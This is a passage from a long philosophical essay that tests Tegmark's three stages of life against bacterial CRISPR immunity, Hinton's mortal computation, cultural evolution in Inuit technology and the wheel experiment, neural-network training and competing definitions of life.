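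To use the record, the cell copies it into RNA and cuts the RNA into short guides, each with the sequence of one fragment. A guide attaches to a cutting protein (Cas9 in some bacteria) or to a group of proteins. If the same virus returns, the guide pairs with the matching part of the virus's DNA and the protein cuts it. In many of these systems, the protein cuts only if there is a short marker next to the match. The virus has this marker but the record doesn't, so the bacterium doesn't cut its own record. When the bacterium divides, it copies the record with the rest of the chromosome, so both daughter cells can recognise a virus they have never encountered.

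Rodolphe Barrangou, Philippe Horvath and colleagues demonstrated this kind of immunity in 2007 with a bacterium that dairies use to make yogurt. They exposed it to viruses, and the resistant survivors had gained new fragments that matched the viruses. The team could change the bacterium's resistance by adding or removing particular fragments.

A new fragment is hardware because it is part of the chromosome, but it is also software because it holds knowledge that determines what the cell attacks. The bacterium acquired the fragment during its own life, though that may not count as designing it. It also passes the fragment on to its offspring, which a mouse can't do with most of what it learns. Defining Life 1.0 as life whose software all comes from natural selection seems to exclude such a bacterium.

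There is still a good case for leaving the bacterium near the bottom of the scale. Its immune system resembles an antivirus program that can add to its list of known viruses but can't change itself, and the bacterium can't use the list to remember where it found sugar. The list is also small. At 2 bits a letter, 50 fragments of 30 letters hold 3,000 bits, or less than 400 bytes. Immunity also spreads largely through natural selection, because few infected cells gain a useful fragment and the descendants of those cells outlive the rest. Tegmark could call the bacterium Life 1.01, but that would not settle whether it had updated its software or its hardware, since the same 30 letters are both something it has learned and part of its body.

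### The quarrel over organisms and machines

Some philosophers think the computer is the wrong comparison. In *Organisms ≠ Machines*, Nicholson (2013) argues that the most important difference is that a machine serves the purposes of whoever makes or uses it, while an organism acts on its own behalf. This matters for software because a program normally works well or badly for a user, and a bacterium has no user. Suber finds the same difficulty with the brain. Describing brain damage as a program running badly seems to require a purpose for the program, although nobody wrote it.

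In his 2026 paper, Nicholson draws on the biologist Paul Weiss, who distinguished systems from aggregates. One can change or remove part of an aggregate without affecting the others, but changing one part of a system inevitably affects others. Nicholson argues that organisms are systems in this sense and have no clear separation between software and hardware. Weiss liked to show his students a six-day-old chick embryo, first intact and then ground into a uniform mixture. The mixture would still have contained the embryo's DNA, but nobody could have used it to rebuild the embryo, because the DNA did not contain everything that had organised it.

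The writer Iain McGilchrist takes another contrast from Nicholson, that a machine can be off and still exist, whereas an organism would die if it stopped for an instant. This seems wrong as a general rule. Clinics freeze human embryos for years and then thaw them, and dried tardigrades (microscopic animals) can revive in water after their chemistry has almost stopped. These organisms, at least, need only a preserved structure to start again.

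Leonardo Impett's objection, in New Left Review, is partly historical. He traces the idea of life as an information-processing system to the cybernetics of the late 1940s, which largely continued wartime research on radar and weapons. He thinks Tegmark goes further by treating the brain as equivalent to present-day computers. *Machine metaphors and ethics in synthetic biology* describes a longer pattern, in which people compared nature to clocks in the seventeenth century, balances in the eighteenth and steam engines in the nineteenth. This pattern is a reason for caution, but it doesn't make the latest comparison false, since some machine comparisons are accurate, such as that of the heart to a pump.

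In *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines* (2021), the roboticist Joshua Bongard and the biologist Michael Levin answer the critics by arguing that the contrast between organisms and machines relies on an outdated idea of machines as rigid, predictable and fully designed. Some machines now learn, and others evolve in simulation and surprise their makers. *Vitalism as Pathos* similarly describes engineers who work with soft materials and membranes and take living things as their models.

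This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that no machine could be like an organism. It helps Tegmark much less, because the neat split between program and device is one of the old-fashioned features. If machines are becoming more like organisms, some of them may lose that split too.

### Software as whatever can change without rebuilding the body

Levin nevertheless finds the word "software" useful. In *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body*, he rejects both the view that organisms are machines and the view that they are fundamentally different from them, and he borrows ideas such as reprogrammability from computing. Experiments on flatworms, which can regrow from fragments, suggest why. Levin and his colleagues cut up worms and briefly blocked the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange signals. Some fragments grew a head at each end. When the researchers cut these worms again in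 plain water, the pieces again grew two heads, so the treatment had caused a lasting change without altering the worms' genes.

Tegmark could adopt a similarly practical meaning. *Hardware and Software*, an encyclopedia article, describes the distinction in terms of tangibility, functionality and malleability, and Tegmark doesn't need tangibility. In a functional sense, "software" means only what can change without rebuilding the body. A strengthened synapse would then count as software even though it is physical, because the girl with the allergy keeps the same brain and uses it differently.

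It is hard to decide how much change amounts to rebuilding. The flatworm's new "software" gave it another head. Exercise enlarges a person's muscles, and a vaccine gives them more immune cells that recognise a particular disease, yet neither change is much like learning French or having a knee replaced. The boundary between hardware and software would also move with technology. If doctors could give people new limbs as easily as teachers teach them French, limbs might count as software, and very little of Life 3.0 would still count as hardware.

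On the functional reading, the stages therefore still work as a rough scale of living things' ability to redesign themselves, from changes that take many generations to changes a creature can make in an afternoon. That may be all Tegmark needs, but there is no longer any deep reason to divide the scale into exactly three stages.

### Mortal and copyable computation

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, considers what would happen if engineers deliberately gave up separable software. Digital computers need precise manufacturing and a lot of energy so that the same model can run on different machines. A machine that learns might instead use low-power analogue circuits, in which a signal can take any value within a range, and learn to exploit their quirks. But what it learned would be of little use on another device with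 different quirks. Hinton calls this mortal computation, because the knowledge is lost when the hardware dies.

Knowledge can still pass from one mortal device to another, but slowly, because the younger device has to practise until its outputs match those of the older one. Schools work in roughly the same way. Identical digital models can share knowledge much faster by averaging the changes to their weights, the numbers in which a neural network keeps what it has learned. Suppose a weight is 0.500 in two copies of a network, and the copies train on different documents. One copy's training would raise the weight by 0.006, and the other's would lower it by 0.002. The average change is an increase of 0.002, so both copies move to 0.502.

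When the copies do this for all their weights, each benefits from both sets of documents. The method works because a given weight has the same role in every copy. It would not work between people, because no synapse in one person's brain has an exact counterpart in another's. Hinton says thousands of copies can share what they learn this way. He thinks this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

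Copying a brain may be impossible, or just far beyond anyone's present ability. Kleiner sees two ways of understanding mortal computation. It may be ordinary computation in a device whose details no outside programmer knows, in which case someone who measured the device completely could copy what it does. Or it may depend on physical properties that ordinary digital computation leaves out, in which case even complete measurements might not be enough. Either way, nobody can currently copy a person's knowledge, so the distinction doesn't affect a comparison with today's AI.

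Hinton concludes that large-scale digital computation is probably far better at acquiring knowledge than biological computation. *Mortal Computation* (2023) is more favourable to the mortal kind, arguing that researchers may have to consider it to build artificial general intelligence. If so, the most capable machines might be harder to copy than today's.

### What substrate independence needs

Substrate independence is the claim that the same computation or intelligence can run on different physical materials. Tegmark needs it only for a Life 3.0 made of machines. Impett describes two results that Tegmark relies on. Engineers can build any logic circuit from NAND gates alone, each of which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. And any computer that has a certain minimum set of operations can simulate any other, given unlimited time and memory. Neither result depends on what the computer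 is made of, so Tegmark infers that computation doesn't either, and that intelligence "needs no body, only an internet connection".

Impett objects that the remark about bodies doesn't follow from the proof about simulation. A researcher can accept the proof and still doubt that a machine could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter, without touching anything. Language models have since learned a great deal from text, which makes the doubt less pressing, but he is right about the logic, because a mind that can run on silicon may still need a body.

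Substrate independence requires intelligence to be a matter of computation. In practice, it also requires another material that can do the computation fast enough and without using too much energy, and a proof that assumes unlimited time and memory can't guarantee that such a material exists. But substrate independence doesn't require brains to have separable software. In Hinton's example, an old device passes a skill to a young one with different circuits without transferring a file. A machine could still learn to do what a brain does even if the brain were thoroughly mortal in his sense. Nicholson's objections to comparing organisms with computers could therefore be correct without ruling out a machine as intelligent as a person.

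The claim about intelligence also doesn't require a computer to be conscious. Kleiner argues that computers that work like today's can't be conscious if computational functionalism is true. This popular theory holds that having an experience such as pain is carrying out a certain computation. If that computation is a program, Kleiner argues, any creature in pain must be able to perform the operations of the instruction set that defines the program. Animals that nobody can program can't perform them. So if any such animal feels pain, pain is not a program, and Kleiner concludes that it must be a mortal computation.

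The argument seems to prove too much. It would also imply that addition is not a program, since nobody can program a circuit wired only to add. Kleiner distinguishes a computation from the function it computes, so he could reply that the circuit and a laptop perform different computations that give the same sums. That might save the argument about pain, where the details of the process may matter. But Tegmark's claim about intelligence concerns what a machine can do, so a different computation with the same results would be enough. Kleiner also allows that digital computers might be able to carry out mortal computations.

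### Copyability as a rival criterion

The ability to be copied exactly separates today's AI from people more clearly than the power to redesign hardware does. Neither can rebuild its own hardware at will. AI tools help engineers design chips, but AI systems still depend on people to make their hardware. However, a company can run thousands of copies of a trained model, store one for years or go back to last month's version, and nobody can do any of this with a person.

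Living things have copied their genes for about 4 billion years, so what matters here is whether a being can also copy what it has *learned*. A bacterium copies its DNA very accurately but has learned almost nothing, apart from perhaps a few hundred bytes of information about viruses. A person learns a great deal but can copy hardly any of it directly. Printers can reproduce a textbook exactly, but every student still has to study it. A trained AI model has also learned a great deal, and because it is stored as a file, what it has learned can be copied exactly.

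This bears directly on Tegmark's account of why humans did so well. Language and writing preserve knowledge, but each new generation still spends years learning to use it. Copying a trained model skips those years. AI already has this advantage, while the advantages of redesigning one's own body are still mostly predictions.

Copyability also has problems as a way to mark a stage of life. A spreadsheet program can be copied perfectly, and nobody thinks it started a new stage, so the criterion would have to apply only to things that learn, and perhaps only to living things. Whether an AI meets the criterion also depends on how engineers build it. An AI that ran on Hinton's analogue circuits would not meet it, just as humans don't. Such an AI might redesign every part of its body, and so meet Tegmark's definition of Life 3.0, but still have to teach its successors slowly, as people do.

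## What counts as designing rather than evolving

Tegmark counts learning as design, so by his definition a toddler's first steps are designed in the same sense as a jet engine. This broad definition matters a great deal because his stages rank living things by how much of themselves they can design. But people may design less of their own behaviour than the word suggests, and the process that produces present AI systems has something in common with evolution.

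### Goal, foresight and understanding

An engineer who designs a bridge has a goal, to get traffic across a river. She also has foresight, because she can work out how the bridge will behave before anyone builds it, and she understands why it stays up. People can have a goal and foresight without understanding why their method works. Bakers in ancient Egypt wanted their bread to rise and knew that adding old dough would make it rise, but no one established that the dough contained living yeast until the nineteenth century.

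Natural selection has no goal, foresight or understanding. In 1868 R. B. MacKenzie, a critic of Darwin, thought that pointing this out was enough to refute the theory. He complained that it put "Absolute Ignorance" in the place of "Absolute Wisdom" by claiming that, to make a beautiful machine, "it is not requisite to know how to make it". In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, Dennett (2009) accepts this description and thinks Darwin was right. He pairs it with an idea he takes from the mathematician Alan Turing, that a machine can calculate perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is. In a Big Think video, he describes both ideas as showing "competence without comprehension".

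Animals often build things without any picture of the finished result. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, in *The cultural evolution of technology*, give the examples of termites, funnel wasps and spiders, which all make elaborate structures. One kind of amoeba, which has no nervous system, builds itself a house about 0.15 millimetres across from sand grains.

An animal that learns by trial and error at least has a goal, such as food. But the first time a rat presses a lever, it doesn't know what will happen, and even after it has learned to expect food, it doesn't understand how the lever works.

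The table compares five processes that produce improvements.

| Process | Goal | Foresight | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | None | None | None |
| Trial-and-error learning | Usually, such as food | None at first; the animal may later expect the result | Not needed |
| Craft tradition | Yes | Good for familiar methods, poor for new ones | Partial and sometimes wrong |
| Engineering | Yes | Often good, through calculation and testing | Substantial but incomplete |
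| Training a neural network | Yes, which the makers express as a score | Better for the overall score than for particular abilities | Good for the training procedure, poor for the resulting mechanism |

### Techniques that nobody fully understands

Craft tradition is the hardest row to fill in, because its products look designed. The Central Inuit of the Canadian Arctic had no springy wood for their bows, only driftwood, horn and antler. A short bow made of these materials tends to break if it is powerful enough to kill a caribou. The Inuit made theirs thin from front to back and wide near the centre, with a backward curve that stored more energy. They lashed a web of sinew to the side that stretches when the archer draws the bow. Wood withstands squeezing better than stretching, so the sinew reinforced the bow where it was weakest. According to Boyd and colleagues, bows and kayaks depend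 on physical principles that only engineers have known, and only for the last two or three centuries.

In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) explain how people could arrive at such a bow without understanding the physics. Suppose a hunter notices that his uncle's bow shoots farther than his own. The uncle's bow is also thicker, tapers less and has its sinew plaited differently. The hunter copies all three features, although only the plaiting matters. If other hunters also copy the bows that shoot farthest, the better plaiting will spread without anyone knowing that it was why those bows shot farther.

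Hunters can also improve a bow by tinkering. If a design is decent but could be better, a small random change has about an even chance of improving it, because a change in one direction helps and the opposite change hurts. A large random change is much more likely to make the bow worse. Someone who makes small changes and keeps the ones that work will therefore improve the bow over time, and the next generation can start from that person's best version.

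Some improvements are accidents, even when people have a goal throughout. In 1824 a Greenland hunter named Jens Reimer wanted to shoot from his kayak without it veering off course, so he fastened a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a European ship's rudder. The plate was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied him with cruder plates, which they hid under the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden plates happened to keep the kayak steady, and over the next fifty years they developed into the modern kayak keel, a solution the hunters had not foreseen.

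One person probably could not invent a whole Arctic way of life. Sir John Franklin's well-equipped expedition starved on and around King William Island in the 1840s, although the Netsilik Inuit had lived there for centuries. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen later spent two winters on the island, learned from the Netsilik and survived. Even people who know what they want to make may be unable to make it. After an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of their older members, the Polar Inuit of Greenland remembered kayaks but could not make them. Migrants reintroduced kayaks about forty years later.

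Boyd and colleagues conclude that "People don't invent complex tools, populations do." They compare this process to the evolution of birds' nests and say the main difference is speed. In one comparison they cite, the dimensions of pots, stone points and houses changed about fifty times as fast per generation as those of jaws, teeth and thigh bones.

The people in these cases may still have understood some of what they were doing. An Inuit bowmaker could have known that sinew stops a bow from snapping without having a theory of tension. Food taboos in Fiji are more direct evidence that a practice can persist without depending on people's explanations for it. Pregnant and breastfeeding women there avoid certain fish that can contain toxins, which reduces poisoning. They share the same taboos but explain them in different ways, so the explanations are unlikely to be what keeps the taboos in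 place.

### The wheel experiment

In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues published an experiment testing whether a device could improve over generations without its users understanding it better. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* describes how French university students tried to make a wheel roll faster down a track one metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a movable weight that could be set in 12 positions, giving 12 × 12 × 12 × 12 = 20,736 arrangements.

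Moving the weights close to the axle made the wheel easier to spin, but moving the top weight, or both the top and right-hand weights, outwards gave it a better start. The fastest wheels had to balance the two effects.

The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries, and each one after the first in a chain began by seeing the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. The average speed rose from 123.6 metres an hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, a little over 70 per cent of the way to the maximum of about 154.

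After their last try, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that there would be no difference. Five pairs tested the effect of moving weights towards the axle, and five tested an off-centre balance. The first students in the chains averaged 4.6 correct answers, and the fifth averaged 4.5. Guessing would have produced about 3.3.

Derex told Scientific American that the students "had no clue about why it works," which seems a little strong, since they did better than chance. Olivier Morin, a researcher who was not involved in the study, points out that even an imperfect understanding counts as understanding, and that the students did not tinker at random. They mostly avoided arrangements that would have slowed the wheel down.

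In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory for the next person. The wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only 6 received one that covered both effects, and 18 received one that covered neither. Students who inherited a theory about the axle did better on the axle questions but worse on the balance questions. They mostly built balanced wheels, so they had little chance to see the effect of balance.

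The test of understanding has since drawn criticism because "no difference" was never the correct answer. A student who expected all three answers equally often would have lost about a third of the marks for that reason alone. François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon built another wheel and used longer tests without the "no difference" option. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, an account by one of the team, reports that understanding rose along with speed.

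In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran the wheel experiment a third time, with 90 participants in Gothenburg. They also graded the theories that participants wrote for their successors. The grades rose over the first four generations, and people who built faster wheels tended to write better theories. Scores on the original kind of test were related to neither wheel speed nor theory grades. The team concludes that the test was flawed because participants were trained to build wheels but tested on comparing them.

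This criticism is fair, but a good theory in this experiment may reflect less understanding than it seems to. "Put the weights close to the axle" is correct, but anyone who inherited a fast wheel could write it after seeing where the weights were. The Lyon result also doesn't show whether students built better wheels because they understood more, or understood more because they had better wheels to learn from. Dennett would expect the second, since he argues in the Big Think video that comprehension is an effect of many competences, not a separate source of them.

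In all three experiments, students worked at a computer for about half an hour on a device that nobody needs. A study of the Hadza, who hunt with bows in Tanzania, avoids this problem. GPS Daily's *Tanzanian bow and arrow hunters offer insight on evolution of technology* reports that hunters get better at making bows as they age, but that the researchers found no evidence that they learn more about why bows work, or that hunters who know more make better bows. Robert Boyd, one of the researchers, said that complex technology can evolve "with only partial causal understanding".

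People who improve a craft usually have a goal and some idea of what to try, but they need only a partial understanding of the device they are making. The device can get much better over generations in which that understanding hardly changes. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) found that people's reasoning played an important part in inventing virtual objects, although groups could make more complex objects than anyone working alone.

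### Understanding in science and engineering

A technique that people use without knowing why it works can fail when circumstances change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* makes this point in reply to the wheel experiment and to similar claims about how people prepare manioc, a root crop. If the usual material runs out, knowing what it did helps people choose a substitute.

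The Royal Navy, for example, prevented scurvy by issuing lemon juice from the 1790s. It later switched to West Indian limes, which seemed just as good to people who thought the acid prevented the disease. The limes contained much less vitamin C, and scurvy returned on polar expeditions with little fresh food. Once chemists had isolated the vitamin around 1930, anyone with the right equipment could test a juice before a voyage.

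Engineers often have this kind of knowledge. They can calculate whether a bridge will hold before they build it and predict what will happen if they replace steel with aluminium. Much of what we now know about traditional bows comes from modern bowmakers, some of them engineers, who tested the old designs. People therefore design, in the full sense of the word, more of their technology now than they did ten thousand years ago.

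But the change is uneven. Engineers improved steam engines for a century before Sadi Carnot explained in 1824 what limits their efficiency. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, but researchers still don't fully know how they work. No single engineer understands every part of an airliner, though a company's engineers may together understand nearly all of it. English has no designer, though it is one of the largest pieces of software that most of its speakers ever acquire.

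Tegmark's date for Life 2.0, about 100,000 years ago, depends on what he means by "design". If learning is enough, the date is, if anything, too late, because other animals learned long before humans existed. If design requires understanding why things work, people did little of it until the last few centuries. His date fits best with a definition in between, in which people have goals and build on what others have found out.

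### How engineers train a neural network

AI systems are neither clearly designed nor clearly evolved. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, usually just calculations on a chip. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results and passes a number on to the next layer. Engineers choose the number of layers and how the units connect. The language models behind chatbots have billions of weights or more, which are usually set to random values before the first round of training.

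Training then repeats a short cycle. The network receives a passage of text and calculates a probability for every word that might come next. (It actually works with pieces of words.) The training program calculates a penalty, which is larger if the network gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. A method called backpropagation calculates how a slight change to each weight would affect the penalty. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty and moves on to more text.

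Suppose a network has a single weight of 0.5, which it multiplies by its input. If the input is 2, the output is 1. The right answer is 1.6, so the error is 0.6, and squaring it gives a penalty of 0.36. If the weight were 0.51, the output would be 1.02 and the penalty about 0.34, so the weight should go up. At a weight of 0.5, the penalty falls at a rate of 2.4 per unit increase in the weight. If the program adds a tenth of that rate to the weight, the weight becomes 0.74, the output 1.48 and the penalty about 0.014.

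A large model goes through this cycle many times, over trillions of words. Its makers usually train it further on examples of good answers, or reward it for answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. They choose the layers, the text, the penalties and rewards, and the size of the steps. But nobody decides what each weight should be, or how the finished network should do a sum or find a rhyme.

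The method a network learns can be surprising. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network added numbers on a dial with 113 positions, much as 10 o'clock plus 4 hours makes 2 o'clock. The network had learned to treat the numbers as rotations around a circle and combine them using sines and cosines. Its makers had only supplied sums and rewarded the right answers. Researchers have also found parts of the mechanisms inside much larger models, but nobody can explain one of those models completely.

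Training differs from natural selection because backpropagation calculates which changes will help, while natural selection works on variants that arise without regard to whether they will help. But the calculation is reliable only for small steps, and it contains no plan for the finished mechanism. Makers have some foresight, since they can often predict how low a larger model's average penalty will be, but it is much harder for them to predict which particular abilities the model will have.

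A pupil who decides to learn French can similarly choose her teacher and textbook, but nobody chooses which synapses in her brain will change. Tegmark says she is designing her software. By that standard, the makers of a neural network are designing its software too, and with far more control over the process. If designing requires understanding the result, then people have never designed much of the software in their own brains either. Whichever meaning Tegmark uses, he has to apply it to both humans and machines.

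### Post-intelligent design

According to Dennett's 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, evolution produced competent creatures long before any creature understood much, and cultural evolution then gradually gave people the tools to understand things and design them with foresight. He uses "age of post-intelligent design" to mean a period in which people increasingly use processes such as machine learning to get results they don't understand themselves. *How humans became intelligent*, The Economist's review of the book, applies his phrase "competence without comprehension" to living creatures as well as computers.

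If he is right, Tegmark's third stage might involve less design in the full sense than his second. Suppose a machine builds its own successor by the methods AI companies use today, choosing a goal, setting up the training and testing the result. It could change far more of its successor than human parents can change of a child, yet understand the new mind much less well than an engineer understands a bridge. Tegmark's scale measures only how much can change, so this would look like progress on that scale even though understanding had declined.

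Hardware wouldn't necessarily be an exception. Engineers understand a chip's circuits in great detail, but not every physical design requires that understanding. In 2006 NASA launched small satellites with antennas that looked like bent paper clips. A computer program had evolved the shape by generating variants, testing them in simulation and keeping the better ones. The engineers knew what they wanted the antenna to do and could measure whether it worked, but they hadn't thought of the shape themselves.

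There are also reasons to expect understanding to catch up. Researchers can read every weight in a neural network they have access to, change one and run the network again, which nobody can do with the synapses of a living person. A machine good at this research might come to understand itself much better than people understand their brains. Post-intelligent design would then be a passing phase. How likely this is depends on whether large networks contain mechanisms simple enough for anyone to understand, which nobody knows yet.

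A third stage could involve as much understanding as the second, but with present methods its software would probably involve less. That would affect whether "design" is the right word, and also how safely a machine could change itself, because a machine that doesn't know why it works may remove something it needs. Dennett worries instead that people may overestimate how much machines understand and give them authority too early.

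### Three readings of "designs itself"

The word "itself" is ambiguous too. Life that designs itself could be an individual that rebuilds its own body, a generation that builds the next one, or a civilisation that builds its own equipment.

Individuals rarely rebuild themselves. In 1961 the Soviet surgeon Leonid Rogozov removed his own appendix at an Antarctic base, and people remember this because it was so unusual. People who need a new knee have a surgeon replace it. Exercise is a more common example, since a person can plan to build muscle, although she doesn't control the details of how it grows. A caterpillar rebuilds itself far more thoroughly, but it doesn't choose to. A language model usually answers questions with its weights fixed, and its makers retrain it. Winfield's imaginary robot explorer would clearly qualify on this reading.

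If building its own equipment is enough for a civilisation to count as designing rather than evolving, humanity qualified long before AI. People descended from tropical foragers had reached the Arctic Ocean by about 30,000 years ago, and Boyd and colleagues say that adaptations to such places were mainly cultural, not genetic. The average winter temperature in the Central Inuit's territory is between −25 °C and −35 °C. They wore layered caribou skins and lived in snow houses that could be 10 to 20 °C inside. A parka does much the same job as thicker fur, but people can make a parka in far less time than thicker fur takes to evolve.

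Tegmark doesn't count equipment like this, or even a spacecraft, as redesigned hardware, although he gives humans an extra tenth of a stage for pacemakers. He seems to count only what is put inside the body, which gives odd results. Glasses would be equipment, but a plastic lens implanted in cataract surgery would be new hardware, even if both let the same person read the same page.

An AI system has no skin to mark where its body ends, and it may run on thousands of chips in several buildings and move to others next month. If those chips are its body, its body grows whenever people build it another data centre. If they are only its equipment, designing better chips wouldn't count as redesigning itself. Anyone who counts chips as part of an AI's body, but not a parka as part of a person's body, needs a reason for the difference. One might be that the AI thinks with its chips, whereas a parka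 only keeps a person warm. But writing and computers also help people think, so much human equipment would then count as part of the body too.

AI can most easily count as something new under the generational reading. In this reading, "itself" refers to a lineage, because the builder stays as it is and its successor has the new design. Human parents and teachers already shape the next generation's software, but they have almost no control over its hardware beyond choosing a partner and, in a few cases, selecting embryos or editing a gene. An AI system that could specify its successor's chips as well as its training would have a kind of control that no human parents have had. It could do this without rebuilding itself while running, and perhaps without understanding its successor any better than people understand today's models.

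## Whether a self-redesigning machine would be alive, and free of evolution

Tegmark expects more of a self-redesigning machine than control over its successors. He thinks it would begin a new stage of life and be free of evolution. He doesn't set out the argument step by step, but it seems to run as follows:

1. Evolved bodies limit what living things can achieve by learning.
2. A system that could redesign both its body and its behaviour would escape those limits.
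3. AI can become such a system, or produce one.
4. Such a system would count as life.
5. It would therefore be "the master of its own destiny".

Premises 1 and 3 are empirical, premise 2 is partly empirical and partly conceptual, and premise 4 is conceptual, since someone could know exactly how a machine worked and still wonder whether to call it alive. The conclusion doesn't follow from the four premises, because it also depends on the machine's surroundings, which could include rivals even if the machine could change everything about itself.

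### Escaping the limits of an evolved body

Tegmark lists memorising all of Wikipedia and understanding all known science among the things no living thing can do. No individual can do either, but this matters less for a civilisation, whose members can look things up and divide the science between them. Equipment helps less with thinking. Someone who owns every book in a library still has to read them one at a time. Nerve signals also travel at no more than about 120 metres a second, while signals in a computer travel at a large fraction of the speed of light.

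A system that could replace its evolved body would escape that body's limits more or less by definition, but it would still be subject to physics. In a computer the size of the Earth, a signal would take at least 40 milliseconds to cross, during which an ordinary processor completes more than a hundred million cycles. Being able to change itself also wouldn't mean that the system knew which changes to make. A surgeon can cut almost anywhere in a brain, but nobody knows which cut would make a healthy patient more intelligent.

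Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, gives two reasons to doubt that present methods can produce a self-redesigning system. One is that a neural network often loses old skills when it learns a new one, because the penalty that guides training covers only the new task. Engineers can mix old examples with new ones, but Erden thinks this would become impractical for a machine that met millions of different situations. The other is that engineers can't improve one part of a neural network and leave the rest alone, as they can with a car, because the network has no separate, understandable parts.

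Both problems are more serious for a machine that rebuilds itself while running than for one that builds a successor. The latter could train its successor from scratch on old and new examples together, and test it before switching over. Erden also objects only to today's methods, and thinks a different approach to AI could make runaway technological progress realistic.

### Five awkward cases for a definition of life

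Every definition of life seems to have a counterexample, as the astrobiologist Sara Walker says in remarks collected on organism.earth. She mentions viruses and fire as hard cases. Tegmark's test is whether a process retains its complexity and replicates. Another common test is whether a thing makes and maintains itself. Walker asks whether it belongs to the lineage that began with the first life on Earth. The table applies these three tests to five cases.

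| Case | Retains its complexity and replicates | Makes and maintains itself | Belongs to life's lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus | Yes, inside a host cell | No, the cell makes its parts | Yes |
| Mule | Its cells do, but the animal is almost always sterile | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat | No, although factories copy its design | No | Yes, as a human product |
| Computer virus | Yes, on a working computer | No | Yes, as a human product |
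| Data centre | No, people have to build the next one | Slightly: it can send work around a broken machine | Yes, as a human product |

The sterile mule is a problem for Tegmark if every living thing has to be able to replicate. He could answer that its cells replicate, or that his definition applies to a whole process of reproduction in which some individuals have no offspring. That seems reasonable, since we still consider a neutered cat alive.

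Brian Keating, the Physics Today reviewer, thought a thermostat fitted the definition better than a bacterium because a thermostat processes complex information. The complaint is weak as it stands, because a thermostat never copies itself, while a bacterium does so, sometimes every 20 minutes. Comparing a room's temperature with a setting also isn't very complex.

A better version would start from the virus. If a virus replicates when a cell copies it, a thermostat might also replicate when a factory copies its design. One possible distinction is that the virus makes the cell copy it, while people choose to make thermostats. But people also choose to grow seedless bananas from cuttings, and a banana plant is certainly alive. "Replicate" can therefore mean that a thing copies itself or only that something copies it. An AI model easily meets the looser standard because a company can copy its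 weights exactly. To meet the stricter standard, a model would have to arrange its own copying, and a fully independent machine would also have to arrange for more hardware.

### Jaeger on self-maintenance and Walker on lineage

In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), the biologist Johannes Jaeger argues that organisms and algorithms have fundamentally different architectures. An organism makes itself. A cell's enzymes build its membrane, the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to work, and the enzymes help make one another's replacements. If this process stops for long, the parts decay. According to Jaeger, this circular organisation gives an organism its own goals, because it must keep working to stay in existence. An algorithm gets its goals from people and doesn't have to make the computer it runs on.

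Jaeger thinks present AI is "too flat" for this kind of organisation, however large the models become. He would rename the field "algorithmic mimicry" and avoid the term "AI agent". He concludes that artificial general intelligence, AI as broadly capable as people, is not possible within the current framework.

He is probably right that today's AI isn't alive in his sense, but it is much less clear that this prevents AI from producing Life 3.0. If a system that only mimics intelligence designs a working chip factory, the factory still makes real chips. If the system also ran the mines, factories and power stations needed to make its own parts, it would be making and maintaining itself, with factories in place of enzymes. Tegmark's definition doesn't require this much. A machine that could design all its hardware but relied on people to build and repair it would count as Life 3.0, though it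 would fail the test of self-maintenance.

Walker doubts that any organism passes the test completely, since all organisms need an environment, and people need societies. She suggests that societies may be more alive than individuals because they sustain themselves. But the degree of dependence varies. Human bodies can't make vitamin C, but they build their own proteins from simpler ingredients, whereas a data centre receives its processors finished. If the self-sustaining unit is a society together with its data centres, the society was sustaining itself long before it had AI.

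Walker argues in *AI Is Life* that technology is already life, the opposite of Jaeger's view. In a passage that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, she reasons that living things today belong to a lineage of information about 3.8 billion years old. Evolution produced more than genomes, she says, and human technology belongs to the same lineage because it would not exist without humans.

Many things would not exist without living things, including dinosaur footprints and most of the oxygen in the air. Walker's emphasis on information helps distinguish AI from these, because an AI model trained on human writing inherits far more from people than a footprint does from a dinosaur. But every case in the table, including the thermostat, belongs to the lineage, and so does a simple tool like a spoon. Walker's view can therefore support the claim that AI is life, but it doesn't give AI a stage of its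 own. For that she needs the further claim that "thinking" technologies are the next major transition in the planet's evolution. Gardels, the editor of the magazine that published her essay, reports this claim.

### Leaving out the word "life"

Tegmark could avoid all this by ranking "systems" instead of living things. The three stages would keep their order, and the change wouldn't weaken the conclusion about destiny, because a machine that could redesign itself would be just as free whether or not it was alive.

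But he would lose his reason for including bacteria and AI in one history while leaving out thermostats. That reason comes from the definition of life, which requires replication. Without that requirement, the third stage could be a single machine that improved itself and never made another.

He would also lose some of the scheme's appeal. Tegmark wants Life 3.0 to turn a "largely lifeless cosmos" into a biosphere that flourishes for billions of years. If the machines aren't alive, a galaxy full of them would be as lifeless as before. Calling them life makes their spread sound like a success for the rest of us, but it wouldn't necessarily be good even if they were alive. Many people would care more about whether the machines were conscious, or about what happened to humans.

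### Selection among machines that somebody designed

Tegmark describes Life 3.0 as "finally fully free from its evolutionary shackles". It wouldn't have to wait for useful mutations, but it might still be subject to natural selection.

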